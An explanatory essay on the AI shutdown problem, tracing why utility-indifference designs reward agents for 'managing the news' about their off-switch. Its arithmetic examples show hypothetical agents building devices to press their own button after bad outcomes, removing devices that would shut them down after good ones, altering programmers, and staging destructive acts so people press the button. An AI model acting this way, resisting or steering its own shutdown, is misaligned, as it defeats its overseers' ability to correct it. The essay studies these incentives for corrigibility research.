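# Managing the news with a shutdown button: why an agent that reasons as if the button stays unpressed chooses badly

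## What is the shutdown problem, and why compensate an agent for being switched off?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither causes nor prevents the press, and otherwise pursues its goal competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues formalized the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. They chose the button as a test case because switching a system off is the crudest form of correction and can be described in a small formal model. They did not expect anyone to build the button into real machines.

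One proposed answer is to compensate the agent, in its own utility, for whatever it loses when someone presses the button, so that it gains nothing by resisting. But the best-known design of this kind, utility indifference, can reward an agent for tying the button to bad outcomes, as if that made those outcomes impossible.

### Why an agent would resist the off-switch

The agents in this literature are mostly expected utility maximisers. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would choose it over a sure 4 but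 not over a sure 6. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change the agent's choices.

Saying that such an agent wants or believes something is shorthand. Thornley points out in *The Shutdown Problem* that an agent that only acts as if it had beliefs and wants raises the same difficulty.

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. This follows from the robot's goal and doesn't require a survival instinct. Suppose its utility function counts good games of chess. A robot that is turned off plays none, so, as *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) briefly puts it, the robot should try to keep itself running. The same is true of almost any other goal. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the programmers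 gave the agent the wrong goal by mistake, it has the same reason to keep running and pursue that goal, and this is the case in which they would most want the shutdown button to work.

Many systems cannot resist being shut down. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not represent the possibility of shutdown and could not prevent it anyway. The shutdown problem arises with agents that can both model the switch and interfere with it or its operators.

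Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains what goes wrong if programmers simply write a shutdown routine into the code of an agent that can rewrite itself. If the agent still searches for ways to make paperclips, and correctly predicts how the routine affects the number of paperclips, it will find that deleting the routine is a good way to make more. Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button would work, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for ways that the official definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil, instead of redesigning the toaster. They think the agent should never have an incentive to resist in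 the first place, so the remedy has to go into the utility function.

### A model with three steps

The model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action, a1. Then the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes a single observation, o, which reveals whether they pressed it and may reveal other things. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down or carry on. Press is the event that the agent observes its button pressed, and not-Press is the opposite event.

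For each first action, the agent has a probability for every observation, so the model allows a1 to affect the chance of a press. For instance, the agent might hide the button or alarm the programmers into pressing it. The agent plans backwards, first working out which a2 would yield the most utility for every combination of a1 and o. It then picks the a1 with the highest expected utility, given that it will choose a2 this way.

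Two utility functions go into the design. The normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want the agent to do while the button is unpressed, and they do not fully trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down safely once someone has pressed the button. Soares and colleagues simply assume that the programmers have a U_S, while admitting that this is unrealistic. An agent halfway through putting up a building, say, might endanger people nearby if it let go of all its heavy machinery the moment the signal came. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that satisfies five desiderata:

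1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to cause the press, whether directly or through other people.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if it is pressed. In the simplest version, U_S gives a fixed reward, c, for shutting down and a smaller one for anything else. If the agent had only U_S, the size of c wouldn't matter, because shutting down would always score higher than carrying on. But when U_S is combined with U_N, c determines whether the agent would rather have the button pressed or left unpressed.

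Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that the programmers press it, and normal operation is worth 10 if they do not. If it guards the button, the chance of a press falls to 10%, but the effort lowers the value of normal operation to 9. If it provokes the programmers, the chance of a press rises to 90%, and the value of normal operation also falls to 9. The expected utilities for three sizes of the shutdown reward are as follows.

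| Reward for shutdown (c) | Leave the button alone | Guard the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 14 | 12.0 | 9.5 | **13.5** |

With a reward of 4 the agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed, and with a reward of 14 it tries to get it pressed. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. In Theorem 1, for any action that costs some normal utility and makes a press less likely, there is always a threshold for c below which the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone. In Theorem 2, for any such action that instead makes a press more likely, there is a threshold above which the agent prefers it. In the example, the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25 respectively.

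Soares and colleagues call the second failure potentially very dangerous, though it may sound harmless because the agent at least ends up switched off. People press the button when an agent misbehaves, so an agent that badly wants it pressed and cannot press it itself has a reason to do something harmful enough to make them press it.

The agent in the example behaves well when c is between 7.75 and 10.25, but the width of this range depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating the button. If guarding or provoking lowers its utility by only 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to roughly 9.78 to 10.03. The smaller this loss, the closer c has to be to the exact value of normal operation, and the loss is presumably small for a very capable agent.

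The value of normal operation also changes. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out perfectly balanced and then wins the lottery. Normal operation is now worth far more, so the old reward for shutdown is too low and the agent has a reason to keep its button from being pressed. After a heavy loss, the same reward is too high and the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. The programmers may not even know the right reward when they build the agent, because it depends on what the agent will be able to achieve. The reward therefore can't be constant and has to change with the agent's own expectations.

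### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already given a method for calculating such compensation. It begins with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A sufficiently intelligent AI would plan around this by first taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being destroyed exactly as highly as defecting successfully, this extra step would only add ways for its plan to fail, so it would most likely leave the detonator alone.

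Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing how much defection is worth to the AI, and anyone who knew that could set its value to zero and would not need the explosives. Armstrong therefore calculates the correction from the utility function itself. He ties the detonation to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, with two possible results, one of which very probably sets off the explosives. He then groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within each group, he adjusts the utility of the worlds with the destructive result by subtracting their average utility and adding the average utility of the worlds with the other result. Both results then have the same expected utility in every group, whatever the original utility function was.

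Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains why he preferred indifference to the simpler suggestion of making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. That belief is hard to define in basic terms, and giving a powerful system a false belief could have unpredictable consequences. Indifference changes the agent's values and leaves its beliefs true. A later survey of such methods, Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), adds that designers could adjust a reward too complex for them to understand fully, and that the indifference would persist even if the agent became much more capable than its controllers. If that is right, compensating an agent has an advantage over guarding it, because compensation would work even if the agent could outwit a guard.

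Soares and colleagues applied a variation of this technique to their three-step model, replacing Armstrong's chance event with the button press. Their formula uses conditional probability. Conditioning on an event B means supposing that B has occurred and counting only the cases in which it has. The probability of A given B is therefore the probability that both occur divided by the probability of B. For example, if 30 of 100 working days are rainy and 70 are dry, and the bus is late on 24 of the rainy days and 14 of the dry ones, the probability of a late bus is 38%. Given a dry day, the probability is 14 out of 70, or 20%.

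Conditioning does not depend on what causes what. Given that the bus came on time, the probability that the day was dry rises from 70% to about 90%, even though the bus's punctuality does not affect the weather.

A conditional expectation is an average over the cases that remain. Write E[U_N | not-Press; a1] for the average normal utility, weighted by probability, over the cases in which the agent has taken a1 and the button stays unpressed. E[U_S | Press; a1] is the average shutdown utility over the cases in which the agent has taken a1 and someone presses the button. The combined utility function is then:

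U = U_N, if not-Press

U = U_S + f(a1), if Press

with the compensation term

f(a1) = E[U_N | not-Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1].

Soares and colleagues call the first part of f a bonus and the second a penalty. The bonus gives the agent what it would have expected to achieve with the button unpressed, which removes the reason to prevent a press. The penalty subtracts what the agent expects to gain from shutdown utility, which removes the reason to cause a press. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call f a compensatory reward and describe utility indifference as the first algorithm proposed for corrigibility. The formula works only if the button has a nonzero probability of being pressed and a nonzero probability of staying unpressed, because otherwise one of the averages runs over no cases. In a setting with many actions and observations, f needs a separate bonus and penalty for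 every partial history, whereas the three-step model needs only one of each per first action.

In the earlier example, suppose that after a press U_S is 5 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a normal utility of 10 in the unpressed cases, so f is 10 − 5 = 5. If the button is pressed, shutting down yields 5 + 5 = 10. If the programmers had set the shutdown utility to 500, f would be −490 and the total would still be 10, so they no longer need to get the scale of U_S right. With the shutdown utility at 5, if the value of normal operation rises to 100, f rises to 95 and shutting down is also worth 100.

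An agent that has received generous compensation still has reason to shut down, because f depends only on the first action. By the time of the press, that action is in the past, and the agent gets the same f whatever it does next. If f is 5, shutting down is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 5. If f is 95, they are worth 100 and 95, so shutting down is still better by 5. Theorem 3 states the general result that an agent which observes Press chooses its second action exactly as a maximiser of U_S would. This also means the definition of f is not circular, since designers can work out what the agent would do after a press before they know f, and then use the answer to calculate f.

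The design fails the fourth desideratum because the agent will not give up even a little normal utility to make sure that the machines and programs it builds respond to the button. Armstrong also concedes that an indifferent agent might dismantle the button for raw materials, and says that indifference needs to be combined with other safeguards.

On tampering, however, the result looks like what the programmers wanted. Each first action now has the same expected utility whether or not a press follows, which is its expected normal utility given that the button stays unpressed. Leaving the button alone is worth 10, and guarding it or provoking a press is worth 9. The agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a press from 50% to 10% or 90%, and the effort still reduces its utility by 1. Even if the effort reduced its utility by only a thousandth, the agent would leave the button alone.

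## Why would an agent build a machine to press its own shutdown button?

An agent built on utility indifference will sacrifice nothing to change how likely a press is, but it will sacrifice a good deal to ensure that a press comes after bad luck and never after good luck. Soares and colleagues derive both results in a few lines of algebra by working out what the agent maximises when it chooses its first action.

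### What the agent maximises

The combined utility U is U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S + f(a1) if someone presses it. In the unpressed cases, the expectation of U is simply

E[U | not-Press; a1] = E[U_N | not-Press; a1].

In the pressed cases, f(a1) is a constant and can come outside the average:

E[U | Press; a1] = E[U_S | Press; a1] + f(a1)

= E[U_S | Press; a1] + E[U_N | not-Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1]

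= E[U_N | not-Press; a1].

The two shutdown terms cancel, so both branches have the same expectation. If p is the probability of a press after a1, then

E[U; a1] = p × E[U_N | not-Press; a1] + (1 − p) × E[U_N | not-Press; a1]

= E[U_N | not-Press; a1].

Now p has dropped out as well. This is the core of Theorem 4, which states that the agent prefers whichever of any two first actions has the higher E[U_N | not-Press; a1], regardless of how else they differ.

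*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer of the 2015 paper, compares this to a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box. An attendant tosses a coin, and the gambler wins the red box's contents on heads and the blue box's on tails. But the attendant has promised to adjust the blue box to match the red one. The gambler should put all $100 in the red box, because both boxes will then hold $100, whereas putting $60 there guarantees only $60. The gambler plays as if heads were certain, despite knowing that the coin may land tails. In the shutdown problem, the red box corresponds to normal operation and the blue box to being switched off.

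The same conclusion follows from Theorem 5. The agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it were sure that the button would stay unpressed. If the button does stay unpressed, the agent also chooses its second action as a U_N-maximiser would.

The agent reasons as if the button will stay unpressed without believing it. It may put the probability of a press at 90%, and it shuts down when the button is pressed. Theorem 5 weakens Armstrong's case for preferring indifference to a false belief about the button, because the agent takes the same first action under both. Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's version of indifference also makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and can lead them to take bad gambles.

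The theorems don't cover a press that is certain, because one of the averages in f is then undefined. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, ran into this problem when he simulated the formula in a small artificial world where the agent could often foresee a press with certainty. He had to replace the undefined average with a number and somewhat arbitrarily chose zero. The agent then went back to lobbying people to press the button later, and Holtman thinks no other constant would have helped.

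Acting as if the button will stay unpressed often does no harm. An agent choosing between two ways of building a bridge, for example, will still pick the better bridge. The assumption causes problems when the button staying unpressed is evidence about something else, as a punctual bus was evidence of a dry day.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to illustrate the problem. The agent now observes two things at once, whether the shutdown button has been pressed and how the coin has landed. Normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever the agent does. For its first action, the agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

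If the agent only watches, the press has nothing to do with the coin. Half of the unpressed cases are heads and half are tails, so watching scores

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5.

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed if and only if the coin lands heads. Every unpressed case is now a case of heads, and building the arm scores

(1 × 10) + (0 × 0) = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm. Theorem 5 also explains why. If someone were sure that the button would stay unpressed, and knew that a reliable arm would press it on tails, they would have to conclude that the coin would land heads. The agent chooses as if it had drawn this conclusion.

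The coin is fair with or without the arm, so the average normal utility, U_N, is 5 in either case. Holtman describes the fault as maximising the expectation of U_N given no press, when the plain expectation of U_N would be more desirable. An agent that maximised the plain expectation would have no reason to build the arm.

The compensation term accounts for the other 5. Suppose again that U_S is 5 for shutting down. If the agent only watches, f is 5 − 5 = 0, so the agent receives 5 when someone presses the button. If it builds the arm, f is 10 − 5 = 5. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and it receives 5 + 5 = 10, the same as it would have received for heads. Over 100 tosses, the agent with the arm receives about 500 from heads and another 500 from tails.

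The agent is right to expect 10 under U, because it receives 10 every time. After tails, carrying on would have been worth 0, so the agent has lost nothing that needs compensating. It still gets 10 because f is calculated from the cases where the button stays unpressed, and the arm has removed all the tails from those cases.

A school could exploit a similar rule. Suppose the authorities give every absent pupil the average mark of the pupils who sat the exam. A head teacher could then raise the school's results by keeping the weakest pupils at home, even if no pupil had learned more. The rule may have been fair while pupils missed exams for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a cold. Similarly, the compensation in the coin case is reasonable as long as the programmers press the button for reasons unrelated to the coin.

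Soares and colleagues call this behaviour "managing the news", a phrase they take from the philosopher David Lewis. The agent arranges for the button to be pressed if the news is bad, as if that could prevent the bad news.

### What the agent would pay for the arm

The agent loses no utility by building the arm in the example, but it would build the arm even at a large loss. Suppose that building it lowers normal utility by k units, however the coin lands. The unpressed cases are then worth 10 − k, and the agent builds the arm as long as this is more than the 5 it gets for watching. It will therefore give up any amount less than 5 units to build the arm.

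Suppose, for instance, that building the arm lowers normal utility by 4, so that heads is worth 6 and tails is worth −4. The agent counts only the heads outcome, so it values building the arm at 6 and builds it. But the average normal utility across both outcomes falls from 5 to 1. The agent gives up four fifths of the expected value of its task for a device that does nothing to advance it, even though it would not give up a thousandth of a unit to change the chance of a press.

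Holtman put a version of the arm into his simulator. His agent runs a car factory that normally builds 10 petrol cars at each step, and it earns a reward of 2 per car before the button is pressed. At the third step, he let the agent build a free arm and take a gamble. If the agent won, it would make 20 cars in that step. If it lost, it would make none and the arm would press the button. With a 50% chance of winning, the gamble yields an average of 10 cars, the same as normal production, but with a 30% chance it yields an average of only 6.

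Holtman tested five probabilities of winning, from 30% to 70%. An agent without compensation gambled only at 70%, because if it lost, it could also no longer make petrol cars. The agent with the 2015 formula gambled at all five. It reasons as if the arm has not pressed the button, which would mean it had won, so it chooses 20 cars over 10 whatever the odds.

The simulation confirms that the formula has the consequence Soares and colleagues derived from it, including in a setting with many steps. It isn't independent evidence about how real systems behave. Holtman's agent doesn't learn and knows its world perfectly from the start. He ran the example mainly to check that his simulator reproduced a known failure.

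*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the problem with a different casino game, which leaves out the arm's most important feature. The blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails, so the attendant puts its average value, $50, in the red box. In this game, the gambler wins the red box if the button is pressed. The attendant then uncovers the coin, and it shows tails. The gambler now wants somebody to press the button, since the red box still holds $50 and the blue box is empty. This is a real danger when nobody updates the compensation, but the attendant could remove it by adjusting the red box after uncovering the coin. The agent with the arm acts before the toss, when it knows no more about the coin than anyone else and its compensation is up to date. It exploits the way its own action affects the calculation.

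### An arm that presses on heads

The same incentive can lead the agent to remove a machine that presses the button. Suppose the agent finds an arm that somebody has built to press the button if the coin lands heads. If the agent leaves the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands tails, so the expected normal utility given no press is 0. If it removes the arm, that value goes back up to 5. The agent will therefore remove the arm, and will again give up any amount of utility up to 5 to do so.

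Like building the other arm, removing this one doesn't make heads any more likely, but it does disable a mechanism that would have switched the agent off. Soares and colleagues point out that the programmers could be such a mechanism. If they would shut the agent down when they saw it receive what U_N counts as very good news, the agent has an incentive to change them so that they wouldn't. Programmers would naturally react this way if U_N were wrong, because an agent with a faulty goal may be most alarming when it is about to succeed.

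Building the arm that presses the button on tails violates the third of the five desiderata, which forbids any incentive to cause a press. Removing the arm that presses it on heads violates the second, which forbids any incentive to prevent one. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, still measures a new proposal against the same list.

The agent still meets the first desideratum, because it shuts down once the arm has pressed the button. It is less clear whether it meets the fifth, that it should otherwise maximise U_N. Soares and colleagues say it does under a suitable reading of "maximise", though in an undesirable way. The agent maximises U_N over the cases in which the button stays unpressed, and it is willing to choose which cases those are.

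### Why the earlier proof does not rule this out

Theorem 4 rules out only the kind of manipulation described in Theorems 1 and 2, which changes the probability of a press and lowers the value of normal operation given no press. Guarding the button and provoking the programmers are both examples. So although the theorem is correct, it does not show, as it seemed to, that the agent has no reason to interfere with its button.

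The arm that presses the button on tails doesn't fit the description. It raises the value of normal operation given no press from 5 to 10, so the theorem that implies the agent won't guard the button also implies that it will build the arm.

Soares and colleagues had warned that their description was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It covers some harmless actions, such as taking extra trouble to make a new subagent obey shutdown commands, which reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. It also misses some manipulative actions, including building the arm.

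The gap was hard to see in the first, simplest model, where the agent observed only whether the button had been pressed. Each first action could lead to only one unpressed observation, which had a single value. Once the agent also observes the result of a coin flip, there are two unpressed observations, and an action's value is an average over them. The agent can then raise that average by changing how often each one occurs.

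The table below compares changing the chance of a press with tying the press to the coin. In the first three rows, the chances of a press come from the earlier example, and the programmers press the button for reasons unrelated to the coin. In the last two rows, only the arm presses the button. The counts are for 100 tosses, and the values leave out the cost of each action.

| First action | Chance of a press | Heads, unpressed | Tails, unpressed | Value to the agent |
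|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Guard the button | 10% | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Arm that presses on tails | 50% | 50 | 0 | **10** |
| Arm that presses on heads | 50% | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the chance of a press varies from 10% to 90%, but the value stays at 5. The chance is 50% whether the agent leaves the button alone or builds either arm, yet the value is 5 for leaving it alone, 10 for one arm and 0 for the other. The agent will therefore give up as much as 5 in value to build an arm that doesn't change the overall chance of a press.

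For a fair coin, a short formula covers every row. Let h be the chance that the button stays unpressed after heads, and t the chance that it stays unpressed after tails. The agent values its first action at

10 × h / (h + t).

Guarding the button raises h and t from 0.5 to 0.9, and provoking a press lowers both to 0.1. Either way, h and t remain equal, so the fraction is still one half. The agent gains only by raising h relative to t, which makes an unpressed button evidence of heads.

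The arm doesn't have to be reliable for this to work. Suppose it never presses on heads but jams half the time on tails. Then h is 1 and t is 0.5, so the agent values the arm at about 6.67 and would pay up to 1.67 for it.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* draws the same distinction for a related design, in which the agent gives fixed weights to the pressed and unpressed cases, whatever the real probability of a press. Its example is an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. A strike is terrible according to normal utility and less bad according to shutdown utility. An agent with a naive combination of the two might try to get its button pressed so that shutdown utility applies. Fixed weights remove that incentive, because the agent can no longer gain by changing the probability of a press. But it can still commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid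 then misses in all the unpressed cases, which are the only ones where normal utility applies.

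## How can a shutdown button make unlikely good outcomes look certain?

In the coin example, the arm raises the value of the agent's task from 5 to 10. It can't more than double the value because heads already had an even chance. The gain is much larger when the good outcome is rare. Soares and colleagues point out that the preferred outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely, so an agent with their formula might take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed after every result except the best one.

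### The outcome pump

Later writers call a button used in this way an outcome pump, after an imaginary device in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The device contains a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner chooses heads and tosses a coin, the owner will see heads, because the pump discards every course of events that ends in tails without affecting the coin itself. Physicists in the story explain that a future containing a reset is inconsistent and so never happens.

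The owner in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. He sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky used the story to argue that human values are too complex to fit into a short wish, and in a note he added in 2024, he stresses that the example isn't about an AI. Researchers on the shutdown problem have borrowed only the pump's mechanism. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent that gives fixed weights to the pressed and unpressed cases would treat its button as an "outcome pump" or "improbability drive".

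The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and the pump almost always resets a future in which the owner presses it. This is meant to leave only futures that the owner can accept, but it keeps every future in which nobody presses the button, whatever the reason. One of these is a future in which a burning beam crushes the owner as he reaches for the button.

Unlike the imaginary pump, which changes what happens, a shutdown button changes only which cases the agent counts in its calculation. The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the agent shuts down.

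### Why the unpressed cases look so good

Whether the button is pressed depends on both the agent's device and the outcome the device responds to. So, as in the coin example, good outcomes are over-represented among the cases where the button stays unpressed.

An investment firm could produce an impressive record in the same way. Suppose it starts 1,000 small funds that pick shares at random and closes every fund that loses money in its first year. Every surviving fund has made a profit, although the firm is no better at picking shares than anyone else. A customer who saw only the survivors might overestimate the firm's skill.

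The agent knows the true odds, but when the button is pressed, the compensation term gives it the average value of the cases where the button stays unpressed. It therefore gains by having the button pressed in more of the bad cases.

### How strong the effect can be

Soares and colleagues don't calculate how strong the effect is for rare outcomes, but a formula for it follows from Theorem 4 and the definition of conditional probability. The lottery and its accompanying numerical examples are illustrative arithmetic, not results from a published experiment.

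Suppose the agent takes a gamble that it wins with probability p. Beforehand, it builds a subagent, a simple machine that watches the result. The subagent never presses the button after a win, and presses it after a loss with probability q. The button can then stay unpressed in two ways. Either the agent wins, with probability p, or it loses and the subagent fails to press, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding these gives

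P(not-Press) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q).

All the wins are among the unpressed cases, so the chance of a win given no press is

P(win | not-Press) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = p / P(not-Press).

Conditioning on an unpressed button therefore divides the real chance of winning by the chance that the button stays unpressed. If the button stays unpressed only once in 1,000 gambles, a win looks 1,000 times as likely as it is. When q is 1, the subagent presses the button after every loss, so the button stays unpressed only after a win, and a win looks certain however small p was.

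Suppose a free lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000,000 utils (units of utility) and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected normal utility is 1 util, and the agent values it at that amount as long as people press the button for reasons unrelated to the draw.

Now suppose the agent builds a subagent with a q of 0.999. A million draws produce, on average, one win and 999,999 losses. The subagent presses the button after all but about 1,000 of the losses, which leaves about 1,001 unpressed cases, one of them a win. The agent averages the prize over these cases, so it values the ticket at about 999 utils. The table gives the results for other values of q.

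| Chance of a press after a loss (q) | Chance that the button stays unpressed | Chance of a win, given no press | Value of the ticket to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0002% | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | certain | 1,000,000 |

The real chance of winning is one in a million in every row. Even with a perfect subagent, the agent loses 999,999 draws out of a million and shuts down after each loss. It still collects 1,000,000 utils every time, nearly always as compensation.

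Such an agent would neglect valuable work to play the lottery. Suppose it could instead do a job worth 1,000 utils. If q were 0.999, it would narrowly prefer the job, but if q were 0.9999, it would value the ticket at about 9,900 utils and play. The expected normal utility of its choice would then fall from 1,000 to 1.

This applies to projects as well as lotteries. A project with 20 independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about one chance in a million of going entirely to plan. If the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever a step fails, it will value the project as if all 20 steps were sure to succeed.

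The agent also has reason to shut down after some successes. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of an excellent result worth 100, a 59% chance of a fair result worth 50 and a 40% chance of failure, worth 0. Its real average is 30.5. Pressing the button after failures would raise the average of the unpressed cases to about 51, and pressing it after fair results as well would raise it to 100. The agent therefore prefers to shut down in 99 cases out of 100, including 59 in which it could have done useful work. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the agent always gets the highest average by leaving the button unpressed only after the best possible result.

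Arbital's *Utility indifference* discusses a fixed-weight design that has the same fault in a weaker form. If the agent gives the unpressed cases a weight of 75%, it acts as if a commitment to press the button after a losing ticket gave the ticket a 75% chance of winning. The other 25% of the weight stays with the pressed cases, where shutdown utility applies. The 2015 formula has no such limit, because the compensation makes the pressed cases worth exactly as much as the unpressed ones.

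### What limits the effect

The subagent in the lottery never presses the button after a win. To allow for presses of every kind, let w be the chance that the button stays unpressed after a win, and l the chance that it stays unpressed after a loss. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

odds of a win given no press = real odds of a win × (w / l).

Yudkowsky uses the same arithmetic for a version of his pump that doesn't always reset. If the pump resets 99% of heads and 1% of tails, tails are 99 times as likely as heads not to be reset, so the odds in favour of tails move from 1:1 to 99:1.

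Button presses unrelated to the draw don't correct the agent's valuation, because they lower w and l in the same proportion. Even if the programmers pressed the button in 99% of cases regardless of the draw's result, a ticket the agent valued at 999 utils would keep that value.

The effect is weaker if the programmers sometimes press the button after good results. If a win alarmed them into pressing it nine times out of ten, w would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the ticket would be worth about 100 utils to an agent whose subagent had a q of 0.999. But the agent would then have the incentive already described to stop people from pressing the button after good news.

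An unreliable device limits the effect more firmly. A rare win looks likely only if the subagent's failures are at least as rare. If the subagent fails once in 1,000 losses and the agent wins once in a million draws, nearly all the cases where the button stays unpressed are subagent failures. Yudkowsky's pump has a similar limit. If its owner asks for something too improbable, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

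The subagent's failures matter even more when losing is worse than getting nothing. Suppose a losing ticket is worth −1,000,000 utils instead of zero. With a q of 0.999, there are about 1,000 unpressed losses for every win, so the agent values the ticket at about −998,000. It will accept the ticket only if it expects the subagent to fail less than about once in a million losses. But with a perfect subagent, it would value the ticket at 1,000,000, even though the ticket's actual expected value is −999,998.

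This restraint works only for losses that U_N counts. If U_N leaves out some kind of damage, the agent will ignore it even in the cases where the button stays unpressed. The restraint also depends on the agent's estimate of q. If the agent wrongly believes that its subagent never fails, it will accept the same gambles as an agent whose subagent really is perfect.

The effect also depends on the agent not learning that it has lost before the button is pressed. In the three-step model it learns of the loss and the press at the same time, but in a longer model the designers could recalculate the compensation after every observation. If the agent then saw that it had lost while the button was unpressed, its compensation would be based only on cases in which it had lost. A press would give it no more than a losing ticket is worth, so before the draw it would value the ticket at 1 util again.

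The agent could get around this by having the subagent watch the draw and not checking the result itself until after any button press. If q is 0.999, not checking raises the value of the ticket from 1 util to 999. An agent compensated in this way has a reason to delegate its gambles and avoid learning the results.

### When a press is certain

In the lottery, the undefined case Holtman encountered arises when the subagent never fails (q = 1) and the ticket cannot win (p = 0), because the calculation then divides zero by zero.

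Armstrong warned in 2010 that his correction might cause errors in the same way if the AI worked out in advance that the chance event could not have its harmless result. He therefore recommended making indifference depend on a quantum measurement, or possibly on a coin toss in a chaotic environment. A person's decision doesn't offer the same protection, because an agent that predicts people well may become certain that they will press the button, as Holtman's simulated agent often did.

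The lottery also helps explain why no number is the obvious replacement for the undefined average, since two ways of approaching the undefined case give different values. If the subagent is perfect, the agent values the ticket at 1,000,000 utils whether the chance of winning, p, is one in a million or one in a trillion, and the value stays there as p approaches zero. But if the subagent has even a tiny fixed chance of failing, the value falls towards 0 as p approaches zero.

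Small errors in the agent's probabilities can therefore have large effects. Suppose a win is physically impossible, but the agent's world model assigns it a probability of one in a trillion. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would value the ticket at a millionth of a util and probably ignore it. An agent that uses the 2015 formula and is completely confident in its subagent would value the ticket at 1,000,000 utils.

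### When only people can reach the button

Even if programmers lock the button away so that neither the agent nor anything it builds can press it, the agent could still get people to press it. Soares and colleagues note that such an agent may commit in advance to destructive acts whenever something goes less than ideally, so that people shut it down in those cases.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes the same incentive. Some proposed designs make an AI behave as if nobody could ever press its button. Such an AI has a reason to terrify its user after every setback, so that the user presses the button. If setbacks lead to presses and presses are impossible, then by the AI's reasoning setbacks must be impossible too. A footnote limits this criticism to some of the proposed designs. The argument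 is theoretical, like the one in the 2015 paper, and neither text reports a system that has behaved this way.

An agent with too large a reward for shutdown would also provoke people into pressing the button, but it would do so whatever happened. The compensated agent wants the button pressed only after bad results, so it may work normally while things go well, and programmers who tested it only under those conditions would see nothing wrong.

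In the three-step model, the agent has to arrange the alarming behaviour in its first action, because the second comes too late to cause a press. It might write a program that starts damaging equipment if a project fails. Unlike an ordinary threat, this works even if the programmers don't hear about it before the setback, because they only have to react to the damage when they see it.

In the lottery example, q now stands for the chance that people press the button after the agent has alarmed them. Raising q from 90% to 99% makes the ticket worth about 90 utils more to the agent, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds about 900 more. The agent therefore gains most by removing the last doubts about whether people will press the button, which gives it a reason to choose acts so alarming that nobody would hesitate.

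The damage does little to deter the agent. If people nearly always press the button afterwards, nearly all the damage occurs in cases where they press it, which don't count towards E[U_N | not-Press; a1]. The compensation term would cancel any penalty for damage that programmers wrote into U_S.

People could weaken the incentive by refusing to press the button when the agent did something alarming. But they would then leave a destructive agent running, and the button is meant to let them stop one.

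## Is this what decision theorists call managing the news?

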